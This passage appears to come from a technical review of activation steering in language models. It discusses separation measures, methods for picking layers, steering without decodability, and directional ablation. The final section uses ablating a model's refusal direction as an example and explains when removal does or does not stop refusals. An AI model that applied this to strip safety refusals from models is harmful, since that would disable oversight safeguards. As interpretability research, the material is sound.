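| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are needed to keep the two groups of activations separable by a flat boundary. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the paired differences occupy. The simpler measures predicted steerability better than either of these.

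Across all the models, the trace ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so a straight line based on the ratio would account for 58% of the variance in steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai also controlled for dataset and for layer separately. Controlling for dataset subtracts each dataset's average, so the correlation shows whether the ratio identifies better layers for a given behaviour. Controlling for layer shows whether the ratio identifies behaviours that are easier to steer at a given layer.

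The rank correlations give weaker support for using separation to choose layers. After controlling for dataset, the pooled rank correlation was 0.56, and the values for the six models ranged from 0.43 to 0.70. A few cases with very high values on both measures can raise the ordinary correlation above the rank correlation.

The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For Qwen3-14B, the correlation was 0.77 with an interval of 0.72–0.82, based on 5,000 bootstrap samples. Neighbouring layers share most of their activations, so the layers of one dataset provide much less information than the same number of independent datasets. If Bhattarai and Alhanai resampled the observations individually, they treated overlapping observations as independent. With 38 independent observations, the interval would be about 0.60–0.87, which still excludes a weak relationship.

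Vector length is also a concern here, because the trace ratio has the squared length of the steering vector in its numerator. For the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated the numerator and denominator with steerability separately. The full ratio generally correlated more strongly than either part alone, except in Qwen3-4B. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, though the steerability scores still come from vectors of unequal length.

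The trace ratio and directional agreement gave similar results because they are closely related. If the paired differences have similar lengths and the two members of a pair vary independently, a trace ratio of T corresponds to an agreement of about √[T / (1 + T)]. Because each measure rises with the other, they rank datasets almost identically, and their success is closer to one finding than to two.

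Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge several limits. Their results are correlations, so a third factor could produce both separation and steerability. All the tests used multiple-choice answers, and better separation might also go with less fluent text when the model writes freely. They tested only contrastive activation addition, and the link may not hold for vectors found by optimisation.

### Does separation show that the vector is right?

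Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that a high trace ratio predicts steering because it shows that the vector has recovered the true direction of the behaviour. They tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true direction. Each activation was a sum of features with different directions. One feature, v₀, was stronger on average in the positive group, while 20 to 120 others were active at random in both groups. In 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, they varied the size of the difference between the groups, the number of active features and how much their directions overlapped.

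The trace ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated vector and v₀. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active features and almost zero with the overlap between features.

The formula for the cosine with the true direction predicts this result. With n independent examples per group and a true trace ratio of T, the expected cosine is about

1 / √(1 + 1/(nT)).

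For n = 400 pairs, ratios T of 0.00025, 0.0025 and 0.025 give cosines of 0.30, 0.71 and 0.95. When n is fixed, the cosine depends only on T, so sampling theory predicts a rank correlation near 1. The experiment confirms that clean data give accurate averages, but it doesn't test steering because it involves no model.

Sampling error also seems too small to explain the differences between most real datasets, where some behaviours respond strongly to steering and others hardly at all. A dataset in Braun's study that just reached a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.94 with the true mean difference at 250 pairs. If the true mean difference were the ideal steering vector, sampling error would reduce the effect by only about 6%. Some datasets converged more slowly, so their vectors could be considerably worse.

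A larger error can occur when the true mean difference is itself the wrong direction. In the artificial data, the groups differed only in v₀, so more examples always brought the vector closer to v₀. If real groups also differ in a confound, more examples bring the vector closer to a mixture of the behaviour and the confound, and the trace ratio can be high for that mixture.

### Choosing a layer by separation

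Where to add a vector is a practical test of any separation score. Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways to choose layers without trying them out first. LayerNavigator, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, adds two numbers for each layer. One is directional agreement. The other, which they call discriminability, is the between-group share of the total variance along the steering direction. For groups of equal size,

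discriminability = d² / (d² + 4),

so ranking layers by discriminability is the same as ranking them by d along that direction.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different score, based on how widely the paired differences spread out. They standardise each coordinate, treat each paired difference as a point, and take the total length of the shortest set of links connecting the points. This connectivity length is 2 for differences of 4, 5 and 6 on a line, and 4 for differences of 3, 5 and 7.

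Discriminability and connectivity length can provably rank layers in opposite ways. If the group means stay fixed and all variation within the groups is multiplied by a factor σ > 1, d falls to d/σ. The links between the points grow by the same factor, so the connectivity length rises. Doubling the variation in a layer with a d of 3 lowers discriminability from 0.69 to 0.36 and doubles the connectivity length. The proof assumes fixed standardisation and covers only the discriminability part of the LayerNavigator score, so the full score could behave differently.

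The theorem does not show which score is better. Connectivity length ignores the average of the paired differences, which is the steering vector. Differences of −1, 0 and 1 have the same connectivity length as differences of 4, 5 and 6, but the first set averages zero, so its steering vector would do nothing. The separation of the groups affects the score only through the standardisation, where more separation lowers the score.

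The comparison therefore depends on experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models, choosing one, two or three layers in each, and averaged the results over six personality datasets, which gives 15 comparisons. They report that their method beat LayerNavigator in ten, tied in one and lost in four when they steered all the chosen layers at once. Those counts match the results for a variant that first scales every paired difference to length 1, which discards the lengths that the theorem is about. The version in the theorem won seven, lost seven and tied one.

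The results for discriminability alone bear more directly on d. Steering the layers with the highest discriminability worked less well than steering randomly chosen layers in ten of the 15 comparisons. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B gave the target answer an average probability of 64.3%. Steering one, two or three layers chosen by discriminability lowered this to 61.1%, 59.6% and 56.4%. Many of the other differences were under one percentage point, with 100 test examples per dataset. The 15 comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same models and datasets. The results still suggest that d is a poor way to choose layers.

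This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.74 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found after controlling for dataset. Both results can be true if the correlation comes mostly from distinguishing poor layers from reasonable ones. Suppose the first ten layers have little separation and steering there has no effect, while the other 20 have more separation and steering there works. The correlation over all 30 layers could be high even if separation didn't predict which of the 20 was best. The studies also used different models, separation measures and outcomes. The choice of outcome matters because a probability near 100% has little room to rise, while a logit difference can keep growing.

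### Steering where the answer is unreadable

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mostly found cases where steering works but the concept isn't readable, the opposite of what Nadaf was looking for. The experiments covered 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations from prompts with 15 correct worked examples, subtracted the average from prompts with 15 incorrect ones, and added the difference to the activations from prompts with no examples.

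Nadaf tested decodability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. The answer counted as decodable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Steering counted as successful if the model answered more than 10% of inputs correctly.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, ten were steerable without being decodable and three were decodable without being steerable. Those three were all in Mistral models and involved reversing a word or flipping the sentiment of a sentence. Even where both tests succeeded, they often did so at different layers. Steering worked best at layers 2–8, whereas the logit lens found the correct answers only at layers 28–32.

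The ten cases show that a direction can control an answer before the answer is readable, but they don't show that steering can work when d is zero. The logit lens only translates an activation into words the model might output. An early layer could clearly represent the task "form the plural" without containing the plural itself, and a probe trained on prompts with correct and incorrect examples might easily detect the task. A researcher who computed d for the answer instead of the task could wrongly reject a direction that steers well.

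Nadaf also found that accuracy without examples or steering correlated with steering success at 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the model. The vectors seem mainly to bring out abilities the model already has. Ability could be the kind of third factor that Bhattarai and Alhanai mention, if a model that does a task well tends both to separate the relevant inputs and to respond to steering.

### Removing a direction instead of adding it

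A successful steering test shows that a push along v is sufficient to change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on v. An ablation test removes the component along v from each activation,

h → h − (v · h)v,

and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Every projection onto v is then zero, so later layers can't use v to tell one input from another. If a direction for refusal is necessary, the model should stop refusing.

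Adding v and removing v respond differently when v is only partly right. If the model's preference depends on the projection onto a unit vector c, and the cosine between v and c is q, then adding a·v raises that projection by aq, so a researcher can compensate for a low q by increasing a. If two inputs differ only along c, removing v reduces the difference between their projections onto c by a fraction q², which a researcher can't change by adjusting the strength.

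| Cosine between v and c | Push needed for the same effect | Share of the difference that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 × | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2 × | 25% |
| 0.2 | 5 × | 4% |

A confounded direction can therefore do well in every test except ablation. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that controls whether the model refuses, and the rest of v tracks prompt length. If harmful prompts in the test set are longer, d may be high. Steering with v works at twice the usual strength. But when harmful and harmless prompts are the same length, removing v leaves three quarters of the difference between them along the refusal direction, and the model may keep refusing almost as before.

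A model can also fail to use information that is decodable from its activations. In Hong and Quan's study, some models described black images even though their activations encoded that the image was missing.

Ablation tests can make a direction seem more or less important than it is. Setting a projection to zero may push the activation far outside its normal range, because activations often have a large component that all inputs share. The model may then stop refusing only because it no longer works properly. Replacing each projection with its average over ordinary inputs avoids most of this problem. Researchers should also check performance on unrelated tasks and compare the result with what happens when they remove other directions that carry similar variance.

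An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is harder to interpret. The model may hold the same information along several directions, or later layers may compute it again from what is left. Removing the direction at every layer and token position rules out some of these explanations, but a model that normally uses both this direction and a second copy of the information along a perpendicular one could still behave as before.
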